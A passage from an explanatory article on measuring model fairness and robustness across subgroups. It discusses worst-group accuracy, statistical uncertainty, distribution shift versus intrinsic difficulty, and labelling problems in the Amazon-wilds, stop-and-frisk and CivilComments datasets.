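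Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, discuss this problem for image classifiers. They took photographs of subjects such as birds, dogs and aeroplanes and used software to redraw them in different visual styles. Each combination of subject and style is a group, so 2 subjects in 2 styles make 4 groups, and 8 subjects in 8 styles make 64. The team gives this formula for the expected lowest accuracy among $G$ groups:

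$$\mathbb{E}[\text{minimum}] = \mu - \sigma\sqrt{2\ln G}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average accuracy and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of accuracy between groups. The formula is an approximation for large numbers of normally distributed scores. For 4 groups it puts the minimum 1.67 standard deviations below the average, whereas the exact figure is 1.03. As the formula implies, the expected minimum always falls as groups are added, unless every group scores the same.

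Their measurements show a less regular pattern. The first three columns of figures below give worst-group test accuracy when the researchers also used worst-group accuracy to choose the model's settings. Each figure is an average over 50 runs. The training method, SUBG, discards examples from larger groups until all groups are the same size.

| Images | 4 groups | 16 groups | 64 groups | 64 groups, settings chosen by top-3 |
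|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aeroplanes | 52.6% | 69.4% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| Birds | 84.2% | 93.5% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| Dogs | 46.5% | 50.1% | 34.9% | 34.3% |
| Plants | 78.6% | 83.2% | 59.5% | 66.9% |
| Aerial scenes | 67.0% | 58.3% | 55.5% | 59.1% |
| Textures | 54.3% | 33.3% | 4.3% | 6.6% |

Worst-group accuracy rose on four of the six datasets when the number of groups increased from 4 to 16, but fell on all six when it increased from 16 to 64. Adding groups makes it more likely that at least one will score low by chance, but here it also raised the number of possible answers from 2 to 8 and changed the variety of images in the training data. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of any fall is due to chance.

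The last column uses the team's alternative, **top-M worst-group accuracy**, which is the average accuracy of the $M$ worst groups. With $M = 3$, a single group that scores badly by chance has less influence on the choice of settings. At 64 groups, choosing settings this way gave a higher final worst-group accuracy on five of the six datasets (all but dogs). The gain was about 10 points for birds, but the gain for aeroplanes was only 1.3 points and within the margin of error. At 16 groups, it helped on only three datasets.

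With 64 groups, even choosing settings by average accuracy led to better worst-group accuracy than choosing them by worst-group accuracy itself on four of the six datasets. Mussard and colleagues still report worst-group accuracy as the final result, so their experiments support using the top-3 average to choose settings but don't test it as the final score.

Unlike the minimum, a percentile doesn't depend on one user whose score is low by chance, but the number of reviews per user still affects it. So a 10th percentile from 25 reviews per user isn't comparable with one from 75 unless researchers correct for chance.

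### Reporting the uncertainty

A single reviewer's score is very imprecise. If the model makes 40 correct predictions out of 75 for an Amazon reviewer, the score is 53.3%. The 95% Wilson interval, a range for the true proportion that works fairly well in small samples, is 42% to 64%. For a Yelp reviewer with 14 correct out of 25, the interval is 37% to 73%. That includes the Yelp average, so this score alone doesn't show that the model does worse for this reviewer than for most.

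Low scorers will also tend to do better if the test is repeated, because bad luck helped to put some of them at the bottom. By the estimates above, a Yelp reviewer who scored 56% would score about 65% on average on a fresh set of reviews, while an Amazon reviewer who scored 53.3% would rise only to about 56%. Statisticians use this effect to improve estimates for small groups by moving each score towards the overall average, a technique called shrinkage. *SureMap* (2024) combines information across groups in a related way. On two tabular datasets, it estimated group performance more accurately than the raw group averages did, with the largest gains for groups with little data.

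*meval* (2025), a software toolbox, reports Wilson confidence intervals for accuracy and can exclude groups below a minimum size. Excluding small groups makes the results less noisy, but Lum and colleagues warn that it can further marginalise people who are already marginalised, because nobody then measures how well the model works for them.

The gap between the best and worst groups needs its own baseline, which is the gap expected from chance alone. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) simulated a moderation system with a 10% error rate in every language. With ten languages and 100 test cases in each, the expected gap between the best and worst language was 9.2 points. With 400 cases in each, it was still 4.6 points. At the 28% error rate of the Amazon model, these gaps would be about one and a half times as large.

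This baseline must use the same number of groups as the real comparison. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, found that comparing the spread among six groups with the difference between two repeated runs inflates the result by a factor of about 2.25, because six random scores normally span a wider range than two. Sabadin and colleagues recommend shuffling the outcomes between groups many times while keeping each group's size fixed. The average gap after shuffling estimates the gap that chance alone would produce.

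The bootstrap, a common way to get a confidence interval, doesn't solve the problem because it resamples data that already contain random differences, which adds a second layer of noise. In simulations by Lum and colleagues with 100 groups of equal true accuracy, none of the 95% bootstrap intervals for the uncorrected variance included the true value, zero. Subtracting the sampling variance once didn't help, but when both layers were subtracted, more than 99% of the intervals included zero. The team also tested a model that predicts income from census data. The share of high earners it correctly identified seemed to differ clearly between racial groups, but after the double correction the difference was no longer statistically significant.

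A reported gap can be almost meaningless when a group is very small. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content moderation system, found that the rate of harmless items flagged by mistake was 7.97 percentage points higher for items with no identifiable language than for English ones. The first group had only 12 harmless items and the second had 46. The gap matches 2 mistakes out of 12 against 4 out of 46, so one fewer mistake in the first group would have put its rate slightly below the English rate. The 95% interval for the group of 12 ran from 5% to 45%, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity in clinical AI* (2026) likewise found its largest estimated gap in a subgroup with substantial uncertainty.

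Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 cases per group give an 80% chance of detecting a group whose error rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 cases per group. Amazon-wilds has 75 test reviews per reviewer. That is enough to estimate how much accuracy varies across reviewers, but too few to identify most of the reviewers for whom the model is moderately less accurate than average.

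## Does the shift cause the gap, or are some users harder to predict?

A model can do badly on a group because what it learned from the training data doesn't hold for that group, which is a failure to generalise. It can also do badly because the group's examples are hard to predict, even for a model trained on plenty of data from that group. Koh and colleagues call this intrinsic difficulty.

One example is a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs, trained on fields in Europe and tested on fields in North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and tightly packed heads are harder to pick out. If the North American fields are denser, a model will do worse there even if it is trained only on North American photographs.

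Measuring the two causes separately takes three accuracy figures. Let $A(\text{train} \to \text{test})$ be the accuracy of a model that learns from the original training data and is scored on the shifted test data. Then

$$A(\text{train} \to \text{train}) - A(\text{train} \to \text{test}) = \underbrace{A(\text{train} \to \text{train}) - A(\text{test} \to \text{test})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{A(\text{test} \to \text{test}) - A(\text{train} \to \text{test})}_{\text{loss from the shift}}$$

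Suppose a model scores 80% on new data from familiar groups and 65% on a new group, while a model trained on the new group's data scores 68% on that group. The shift then causes only 3 points of the 15-point gap, and the other 12 arise because the new group is harder to predict.

### Five possible comparisons

Koh and colleagues describe five ways to get the in-distribution score that they compare with the score on shifted data.

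| Comparison | Training data | Test data | Controls for difficulty? | WILDS datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Shifted | Shifted | Yes | None |
| Mixed-to-test | Original and shifted | Shifted | Yes | Cell images, wheat, land use, poverty maps |
| Train-to-train | Original | Original | Only if both sets of domains are equally difficult | Wildlife photographs, tumour images, computer code |
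| Random split | Shuffled mixture | Shuffled mixture | No | Molecules |
| Average | Original | All groups, scored by their average | No | Amazon reviews, toxic comments |

A **test-to-test** comparison is the cleanest because it changes only the training data. A fair comparison needs about as much labelled data from the test domains as the original training set contains. None of the ten WILDS datasets has that much, although the WILDS paper uses this comparison in several side experiments.

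In a **mixed-to-test** comparison, researchers replace some training examples with examples from the shifted data. On satellite images, this raised accuracy in the worst region from 32.3% to 48.6%. Harder test images can't explain the 16.3-point difference, since both models are tested on the same kind of images. The method may understate how much accuracy the shift removes, because one model has to fit both kinds of data. But if one model can do well on both, it is at least possible to overcome the shift.

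A **train-to-train** comparison needs no extra data or training. It is fair when there are many domains and researchers split them at random, as with the code repositories in WILDS. The Amazon reviewers were also drawn at random from one pool, so this comparison is a reasonable way to measure the drop of about 3 points in average accuracy on unseen reviewers.

It can't explain the much larger gap between the average reviewer and the 10th percentile. Reviewers are in the bottom tenth because the model does badly on them, so their reviews may be harder than everyone else's. For this gap, Koh and colleagues used the "average" comparison, which subtracts the 10th-percentile accuracy from the average and doesn't control for difficulty.

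A test-to-test comparison would mean training a model only on reviewers in the bottom tenth. The test set has about 133 of them, with 75 reviews each. Training on all 10,000 of these reviews, 4% of the size of the training set, would leave none for testing. Recovering the star ratings of the extra reviews that Sagawa and colleagues released would provide about 27,000 more reviews by these people to train on. That is only a ninth of the size of the original training set, so a poor result could be due to a shortage of data.

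### Product categories and later years

A product category has far more reviews than an individual user does, so Koh and colleagues could run the test-to-test comparison on categories. They trained BERT on reviews of books, films and television, home and kitchen products, and electronics, and it was 75.4% accurate on new reviews in those four categories.

The model scored higher than that on 18 of the 23 categories absent from its training data, reaching 83.1% on All Beauty. Training on books and electronics is unlikely to prepare a model better for beauty products than for books and electronics, so the beauty reviews are probably easier to predict.

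Clothing, Shoes and Jewelry shows the opposite problem, a loss that a train-to-train comparison would miss. The model scored 75.2% there, 7.8 points below the 83.0% scored by a model trained on clothing reviews. But clothing reviews are easier to predict, so 75.2% was still almost the same as the model's score on the familiar categories. For Pet Supplies, the model scored 76.8% and one trained on that category scored 78.8%, a difference small enough for chance to matter with roughly 1,000 test reviews per category. Most other categories showed smaller losses or none, but the true losses could be larger because some of the single-category models had much less training data.

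The team also compared training on books alone with training on all four categories, keeping the number of training reviews the same. The broader training data gave higher accuracy on 20 of the 23 unseen categories, usually by 1 to 3 points. Both models were tested on the same reviews, so the difficulty of those reviews can't explain the improvement.

Similar experiments on shifts over time found small losses. On Amazon reviews, a model trained on data from 2000 to 2013 averaged 76.0% accuracy on reviews from 2014 to 2018. Training on the later years instead raised accuracy by at most 1.1 points in any year. On Yelp reviews, the largest loss was about 3 points, in 2018, when the model trained on earlier reviews scored 76.7% and the one trained on later reviews scored 79.6%.

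The Yelp model's accuracy was 71.4% on the years it had trained on and 76.0% on the later years. The later reviews were easier to predict, so comparing these two figures doesn't isolate the effect of time. A model trained on recent reviews did slightly better on the later years than this one did.

### A disparity that more relevant data did not reduce

Koh and colleagues also examined records of pedestrians whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, under the city's stop-and-frisk policy. The task was to predict whether the person had a weapon, using only what the officer could observe before the stop. The team opposes the policy and any version of it that uses machine learning. They used the records as a realistic example of data shaped by biased policing.

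They measured precision, the share of people flagged by the model who had a weapon, with the threshold set so that the model found 60% of all weapons. Precision was much lower for Black pedestrians than for white ones, and lower in the Bronx than in any other borough. To see whether training data could explain this, they trained new models only on stops of Black pedestrians or only on stops in the Bronx, and compared them with models trained on the same number of stops drawn from all pedestrians.

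| Group tested | Trained on all pedestrians | Trained on this group only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Black pedestrians | 13.5% | 13.1% |
| Pedestrians in the Bronx | 7.5% | 7.4% |

Training on the worst-served group made no useful difference. For white pedestrians, precision was about 36% whether the model trained on everyone or only on Black pedestrians. The worst-served groups were also not rare, since Black and Hispanic people made up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues concluded that the records were noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. They did not test Group DRO, because giving more weight to these groups was unlikely to help.

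The choice of measure probably contributes to the gap as well. Among people stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, Black people were a fifth as likely as white people to have one. Suppose a model flags 60% of the people with weapons and 10% of those without. If 15% of a group's members are carrying weapons, precision is 51%. If only 3% are, it is 16%, even though the model distinguishes people with weapons from those without equally well in both groups. If police stop one group on weaker grounds, the model's precision will therefore be lower for that group.

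Calling this difficulty "intrinsic" means that more examples of the same kind won't help. The difficulty doesn't necessarily come from the people themselves, and Koh and colleagues suggest that additional information about each stop might reduce it.

### The same words with different stars

In product reviews, a model that sees only the text is missing information such as who wrote it. Suppose Ana and Ben both often write "Works well, no complaints", but Ana gives five stars with these words and Ben gives four. The model has to make the same prediction for both. If 70% of the reviews with this text come from people like Ana, the best prediction is five stars. Even a larger model would then be right only 70% of the time on average, but it would always be right for Ana and never for Ben.

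In general, the highest accuracy that any model can reach from the text alone is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_y P(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $x$ is the text, $y$ is the star rating and the average is over all reviews. For a model that also knows the user $u$, the limit is $\mathbb{E}_{x,u}[\max_y P(y \mid x, u)]$, which is never lower and is higher whenever knowing the user changes the best prediction.

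Ben's reviews are not intrinsically difficult, because a model trained only on them would predict four stars and be right. The problem is that one model can't suit both Ana and Ben without knowing who is writing. So there are at least three reasons why a model may do badly on a reviewer, and they respond differently to new training data:

| Reason for the low score | Train only on this reviewer | Add this reviewer to everyone else's data |
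|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar words or products | Helps | Helps |
| A personal rating scale | Helps | Helps only if the model can recognise the writer |
| Text that says little about a rating that varies | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |

Several papers document that reviewers use the same rating scale differently. Pang and Lee (2005), in *Seeing stars*, quote the film-review site Rotten Tomatoes, which explained that 2.5 stars out of 4 is always negative from some critics but can be positive from others. *Predicting a Business Star in Yelp from Its Reviews Text Alone* (2014) shows two reviewers who seem equally pleased with a restaurant, but one gives it five stars and the other three. *Boost Phrase-level Polarity Labelling with Review-level Sentiment Classification* (2015) reports that many users of a restaurant site give four stars whatever they write. Their text is useless for predicting the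 rating, but a model that had learned their habit would nearly always be right.

Some reviews also seem to contain too little information to predict the rating, even when the writer's scale is known. Pang and Lee tested themselves on pairs of film reviews, each pair by a single critic, and judged which review was more positive or whether the two were equal. They were right every time when the ratings differed by at least one and a half stars, but 83% of the time for a difference of one star and 69% for half a star. One critic they quote admits that a grade sometimes reflects an overall impression that the review leaves out. Pang and Lee also trained a separate model for each of four critics and found one critic's reviews noticeably easier to classify than the others'. Each model was trained on reviews by the critic it was tested on, so unfamiliarity can't explain the difference, though the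 critics' mix of ratings might.

People can also be inconsistent with themselves. *Less Can Be More* (2023) notes that recommendation-system researchers call the resulting limit on accuracy the "magic barrier".

A newer study, *Fault of Our Stars* (Abaiyan, Sutharsan and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the match between words and stars varies with experience. The study used a language model to classify the text of 16,156 reviews of Sri Lankan tourist attractions as negative, neutral or positive. It then compared these labels with the star ratings, counting one or two stars as negative, three as neutral and four or five as positive. The two disagreed in 18.6% of reviews, but the language model was wrong on 17% of a hand-labelled sample, so its mistakes could account for much of the disagreement.

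Reviewers with more than 100 contributions were roughly twice as likely to have a mismatch between text and stars as those with five or fewer. Positive text with only three stars made up 40.4% of the experienced group's mismatches and 27.4% of the novices'. Experienced reviewers may write in ways that are harder for the language model to classify. But if they use stars differently, and the same holds for product reviews, the difference matters for Amazon-wilds, where every reviewer has written at least 150 reviews.

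### When the relation between text and rating changes

Researchers often divide distribution shifts into changes in the inputs (covariate shifts, or X-shifts) and changes in how the label depends on the input (outcome shifts, or Y|X-shifts). For a model that predicts star ratings from review text, a new reviewer who writes about unfamiliar products, such as fishing tackle, causes an X-shift, while one who gives fewer stars for the same words causes a Y|X-shift.

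Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, start from a standard formula that divides a rise in average error between the two. Let $Z_0(x)$ be the expected error on text $x$ under the old relation between text and label, and $Z_1(x)$ the expected error under the new one. With $E_0$ and $E_1$ for averages over the old and new texts, the rise is

$$\underbrace{E_1[Z_0] - E_0[Z_0]}_{\text{change in the texts}} + \underbrace{E_1[Z_1 - Z_0]}_{\text{change in the relation}}$$

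Suppose a model is wrong on 40% of one-line reviews and 20% of longer ones. If one-line reviews go from 10% of the data to 50%, its error rises from 22% to 30%. If the new reviewers are also stricter, and this adds 5 points to the error on both kinds of review, the total is 35%. Of the 13-point rise, 8 points come from the change in the texts and 5 from the change in how ratings relate to the texts.

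The first part still mixes unfamiliarity with difficulty. One-line reviews may be hard for any model, in which case the 8 points don't show a failure to generalise. Telling the two apart still requires a test-to-test comparison. The formula also covers only the average error, so Singh and colleagues developed a test for whether either kind of shift seriously harms performance in any sizeable subgroup.

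In tabular data about people, changes in the relation between features and outcome (Y|X-shifts) seem to be the more common problem. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a testbed called WhyShift, whose latest version covers 172 pairs of training and test distributions from eight datasets. Y|X-shifts were the most common kind, and training methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

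*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) tests 7,650 shifts between places and attributes Y|X-shifts in tabular data to missing variables. By contrast, according to the paper, X-shifts dominate in image data because people label different images consistently, and research on language is also mostly concerned with X-shifts.

Star ratings probably have more in common with the tables. Each reviewer labels their own review on a personal scale, and a text-only model has no variable for that scale. In CivilComments, by contrast, people other than the author judged whether each comment was toxic, so a new author doesn't introduce a new scale.

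### Testing whether a writer is difficult or unfamiliar

Geva and colleagues, whose experiments with held-out question writers appear earlier, also tried to separate how hard a writer's questions are from how unfamiliar the writer is to the model. They first checked whether knowing the writer helps BERT, by adding a code identifying the writer to each question. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, but that increase could be due to chance.

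Next, they held out each dataset's five most productive writers, one at a time, and compared the results with random splits of the same size. On OpenBookQA, scores ranged from 13.5 points below the matching random split to 8.2 points above it. These figures alone are hard to interpret because a model can score well on a writer whose questions are easy, even if it has learned nothing about how that person writes.

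The researchers therefore moved 10%, 20% and then 30% of the held-out writer's questions into the training set, removing other questions to keep its size the same. If the questions were inherently difficult, adding a few examples from the same writer should make little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points for all five writers, which means that much of the earlier error came from the model's unfamiliarity with the writer. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that it varied between writers mostly because some wrote harder examples. MNLI is also far larger, with about 400,000 examples by 380 people, compared with about 5,500 by 84 people in OpenBookQA.

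Some of the improvement may come from subjects a writer returns to, as well as from habits of style. The results are also from BERT in 2019, which answered only about half the OpenBookQA questions correctly, so the size of the effect may be quite different for a current model.

The Amazon results allow a similar check. The gap between the average and the 10th percentile is almost as large for reviewers in the training data as for new ones, so a reviewer's absence from that data seems to explain little of the gap. This check is weaker than the one by Geva and colleagues, because each reviewer supplied only about 0.08% of the training data, which may be too little for the model to learn one person's vocabulary or use of the rating scale.

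An uneven mix of star ratings doesn't seem to explain the gap either. When Koh and colleagues reweighted the training data so that each rating counted equally, the 10th percentile for unseen reviewers fell from 53.8% to 52.0%, and the average fell from 71.9% to 68.6%. Apart from chance, the most likely remaining causes are personal rating scales and uninformative text, and we can't distinguish them with a text-only model. Giving the model some of each reviewer's past ratings would help, because those ratings show how the person uses the scale but don't make a vague review more informative.

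## How are groups defined when the authors are unknown?

Researchers working with anonymous comments may not know which comments share an author, or anything about the people who wrote them. CivilComments-wilds, the toxic-comment dataset in WILDS, avoids this problem by grouping comments by the demographic identities they mention.

### How the comments got their labels

The comments come from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites that has since closed. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, released about 1.8 million of them with labels from crowdworkers. The crowdworkers rated each comment "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic", where "toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave a conversation. A comment counts as toxic if at least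 half of its raters chose "toxic" or "very toxic", and 8% of comments meet this threshold.

For about 450,000 comments, raters also marked on a list which genders, religions, ethnicities and other identities each comment refers to. A keyword search would have been cheaper but would miss phrases such as "people who do not believe in any god".

These 450,000 comments are not a random sample of what people posted. The curators began with about 250,000 random comments, then added roughly as many that a model or a word search had picked out as likely to mention an identity (Marchiori Manerba, Guidotti and colleagues, 2022, *Bias Discovery Within Human Raters*). Such comments would therefore make up a smaller share of those on a news site than in the benchmark, and average accuracy there would probably differ.

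Many comments had fewer than the minimum of ten raters that Koh and colleagues report. The 1.8 million comments have 15.9 million toxicity ratings, an average of 8.8 each, and some comments have thousands. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, reports that 66% of comments have only four raters, so a two–two tie is enough to label them toxic. If 30% of all raters would call a comment toxic, four raters chosen at random would give it a toxic label 35% of the time, and ten raters would do so 15% of the time. Some of a model's "mistakes" on this dataset are therefore probably due to chance in who rated the comment.

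Koh and colleagues assigned whole articles at random to the training, validation and test sets, which contain 269,038, 45,180 and 133,782 comments respectively. All the comments on an article are in the same set, so a model can't benefit from having trained on other comments on the same article. But the split doesn't group comments by commenter, so someone who commented on several articles may appear in all three sets.

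### Eight identities, sixteen groups

The benchmark scores models on eight identities, each of which it divides into toxic and non-toxic comments:

| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic test comments | Toxic test comments | Share toxic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Female | 14,179 | 2,270 | 14% |
| Male | 12,092 | 2,203 | 15% |
| Christian | 12,101 | 1,260 | 9% |
| White | 5,723 | 2,246 | 28% |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 1,627 | 23% |
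| Black | 3,335 | 1,537 | 32% |
| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 1,216 | 27% |
| Other religions | 2,980 | 520 | 15% |

Dividing by label matters because overall accuracy doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 comments about each of two identities are toxic, and that a model gets 100 of the 1,000 wrong for each identity. For the first, all 100 mistakes are harmless comments that the model flags. For the second, they are all toxic comments that it misses, half of the 200. Accuracy is 90% for both identities, but people discussing the first have their harmless comments removed, and people reading about the second see a lot of abuse. A model that never flags anything would be 91% accurate on comments that mention Christians and 68% accurate on those that mention Black people, but 0% accurate on every group of toxic comments.

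The raters' list had many more than eight identities. Koh and colleagues merged some of the rarer ones so that each of the sixteen groups would have at least 500 test comments. "LGBTQ" combines five of the original options, including gay or lesbian, bisexual and transgender. "Other religions" combines Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and any other religion. They dropped psychiatric or mental illness, which the original competition had scored, because it had too little data. They note that models seemed to do better on it than on the other identities, so it probably wouldn't have been the worst group.

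Merging identities into larger groups makes the scores more precise but harder to interpret. In the data that Borkan and colleagues released, 10,997 comments mention gay or lesbian people and 2,499 mention transgender people, so a model could do badly on comments that mention transgender people without lowering the LGBTQ score much. The benchmark also groups comments about Jews with comments about atheists, although the two have little in common. The raters' list included Asian and Latino people, but comments about them don't form a group in the benchmark.

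The groups overlap, since a comment about Black women counts under both identities. The sixteen group sizes add up to 71,854, so at least 61,928 of the 133,782 test comments (46%) mention none of the eight identities and belong to no group. These comments count towards the average accuracy but not the worst-group accuracy.

The total of 71,854 is also the exact size of the CivilComments test set in *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets. This version of the test set evidently counts a comment once for each identity it mentions and leaves out comments that mention none. Average accuracy on it is therefore not comparable with average accuracy on the WILDS dataset of the same name.

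### Why the metric changed

The data first served for a competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning contests. The competition score was a weighted combination of several AUCs (the AUROC measure from earlier), which here show how often a model ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one. Borkan and colleagues had proposed three for each identity:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the identity.
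- BPSN AUC compares harmless comments that mention the identity with toxic comments that don't.
- BNSP AUC compares toxic comments that mention the identity with harmless comments that don't.

Koh and colleagues wanted a simpler metric, so after discussing it with the dataset's creators, they replaced the combination with worst-group accuracy. They also point out that subgroup AUC can mislead when a site can't set a different threshold for each identity. Suppose a model gives harmless comments about gay people a score of 0.6 and toxic ones 0.9, while it gives harmless comments about anything else 0.1 and toxic ones 0.5. Subgroup AUC for gay people is a perfect 1, because every toxic comment about them scores higher than every harmless one. But a site that removes all comments scoring 0.5 or more would remove every harmless comment about gay people. BPSN AUC would reveal the problem because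 it would be zero.

*Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) reports that pinned AUC, an earlier measure, doesn't work when the share of toxic comments differs between identities. Here that share ranges from 9% to 32%.

Worst-group accuracy also has a drawback, because it depends on the threshold for flagging a comment as toxic. Lowering the threshold makes a model flag more toxic comments and more harmless ones, so the lowest accuracy can shift from a toxic group to a non-toxic one even if the model ranks the comments as before.

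### The result of standard training

The accuracies given earlier for DistilBERT, 92.2% on average and 56.0% in the worst group, are means over five training runs. The worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.6 points across those runs.

Koh and colleagues give an accuracy of 57.4% for toxic comments that mention other religions, which is the smallest group. With 520 comments, the standard error is

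$$\sqrt{\frac{0.574 \times 0.426}{520}} \approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 53% to 62%. For the largest group, harmless comments that mention women, the standard error is only about 0.3 points. Koh and colleagues made their test set three times as large as the original one. Without that change, the smallest group would have had about 170 comments and a standard error of 3.8 points.

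Averaging over five runs doesn't remove this error, because all five use the same 520 comments. Variation between runs adds a standard error of about 1.6 points (3.6 ÷ √5), which brings the total to roughly 2.7. The 36-point gap between the average and the worst group is far too large to be chance, but a difference of 3 or 4 points between two training methods could be. The group with the lowest accuracy may also change from run to run, which would explain why the worst-group average of 56.0% is slightly below the 57.4% for other religions.

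The worst group here consists of toxic comments that the model misses, whereas Koh and colleagues designed the test out of concern that models flag harmless comments for mentioning certain identities. Much of the 36-point gap probably arises because most comments are harmless, so a model that minimises its average error learns to favour "not toxic", whatever identity a comment mentions. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) likewise attributes most of the imbalance between the sixteen groups to the scarcity of toxic comments. Giving the two labels equal weight in training, without using the identities, raises worst-group accuracy by 13 points.

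The effect of identity is easier to see when we compare comments with the same label. Koh and colleagues report accuracy on all sixteen groups for a model trained with the two labels balanced. On harmless comments, the model was 72% to 81% accurate for those that mention Black, White, LGBTQ or Muslim people, and 87% to 93% accurate for the other four identities. Comments that mention the first four identities are also the most often toxic. On toxic comments, the model was most accurate for those that mention Black people (79.6%) and least accurate for those that mention Christians (69.2%). It was thus more likely to flag comments that mention Black people, whether or not they were toxic.

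The group with the lowest accuracy can differ from one model to another. For a model in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), it was harmless comments that mention Black people, with an accuracy of 44.0%. Two models with the same worst-group accuracy may have opposite faults, so researchers should report which group was the worst.

### What the scores leave unsettled

Koh and colleagues acknowledge several limits, including that the groups may differ in intrinsic difficulty. A test-to-test comparison could check this, but some groups have too few comments to train a good model on those comments alone. For example, fewer than 4% of the training comments mention Black people. The gap between groups could therefore come partly from harder comments or noisier labels.

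A more recent experiment suggests that difficulty does play a part. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT in the standard way on 160,000 comments from the same source. Subgroup AUC was 0.93 for comments that mention Christians but only 0.76 for those that mention Black or White people. This measure compares comments about the same identity, so giving every comment about Black people a higher score would not lower it. The model had trouble telling toxic comments from harmless ones within these groups. The figures for these two groups are imprecise because they are based on only 146 comments that mention Black people and 276 that mention White people.

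Surana also found that the model was overconfident on comments that mention identities, which affects sites that send uncertain cases to human moderators. When the model set aside the 30% of comments it was least sure about, its overall error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. But the error rate on the remaining comments that mention White people was still more than 11 points higher than on comments that mention no identity.

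Another limit is that worst-group accuracy treats a missed toxic comment and a wrongly flagged harmless one as equally serious. Suppose a site receives a million comments, 8% of them toxic, and its model is 75% accurate on both toxic and harmless comments. It misses 20,000 toxic comments and flags 230,000 harmless ones. Some sites would accept those errors and others wouldn't, but the benchmark gives the model the same score either way.

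Most combinations of identities are too rare to measure a model's accuracy on them. Eight identities and two labels allow 512 combinations, and the test set averages 261 comments per combination, spread very unevenly. Estimating an accuracy near 57% to within 5 points requires about 380 comments. For example, the benchmark probably couldn't show whether a model does especially badly on toxic comments about Black Muslims.

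Most of the comments also date from a single year. New insults and new subjects of argument have appeared since then, and a good score on these comments doesn't show that a model can handle them.

### Who decides what is toxic?

Koh and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity is subjective, and later research has shown that the choice of raters matters most for comments that mention an identity, which are the focus of this benchmark. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had 25,500 Civil Comments rated again by three groups of Americans: African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control group who were neither. Each group gave every comment five ratings on a four-point scale. The African American raters' average differed from the control group's by at least one point on 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ raters' average did so on 12.5%. Of the comments with these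 differences, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of the comments on which the averages were equal.

The disagreements went in both directions, and all three groups of raters were about equally likely overall to call a comment toxic. Changing the raters would therefore change which comments are labelled toxic but have little effect on how many. Some of the disagreement is due to chance, because an average of five ratings is imprecise, and chance matters most for borderline comments. Whether the disagreement comes from the raters' identities or from ambiguity in the comments, the labels are least reliable for the comments that determine the worst-group score.

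Marchiori Manerba and colleagues sorted 8,034 of the original raters into six clusters by how well their ratings matched the final labels for each identity. Three small clusters matched well in general but much less well on one identity each (women, Buddhists and mental disability, respectively). This analysis is preliminary, and the researchers had to fill in missing values for raters who had seen few comments about some identities.

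*ModelCitizens* (2025), a dataset, compares toxicity ratings from members of the group that a text is about with ratings from non-members. Non-members gave higher toxicity ratings than members did to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. For content about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the disagreements were more evenly balanced. If the same holds for Civil Comments, using members' labels would move some comments about Black people from the toxic group to the non-toxic one. A model that classifies those comments as non-toxic would then be scored as correct instead of wrong.

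Asking a group's members wouldn't settle every case. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that communities have reclaimed, argues that a simple division into members and outsiders misses disagreements among members.

Context may change the labels even more than the choice of raters. The original raters saw each comment without the one it replied to. Yue compares their labels with those from a later project, in which raters saw both. On the same set of about 9,900 replies, the original raters called 7.2% toxic and the later raters 1.2%, though the later raters may simply have been more lenient. If toxic comments about other religions, the smallest group, became rarer in the same proportion, the group would shrink from 520 comments to about 87, and its standard error would rise from 2.2 to 5.3 percentage points.

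Relabelling the data with a language model would be cheap but would introduce new errors. Yue tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1.25 million Civil Comments. It labelled 22% of them toxic, compared with 7.6% for the raters, and was especially likely to flag comments containing the word "you". Among comments that the raters considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word and 51% of those with four or more. It labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". All seven language models in the study had this bias to some degree. Anyone relabelling the identity groups this way would need to check for similar bias with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

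### Groups that are not about people

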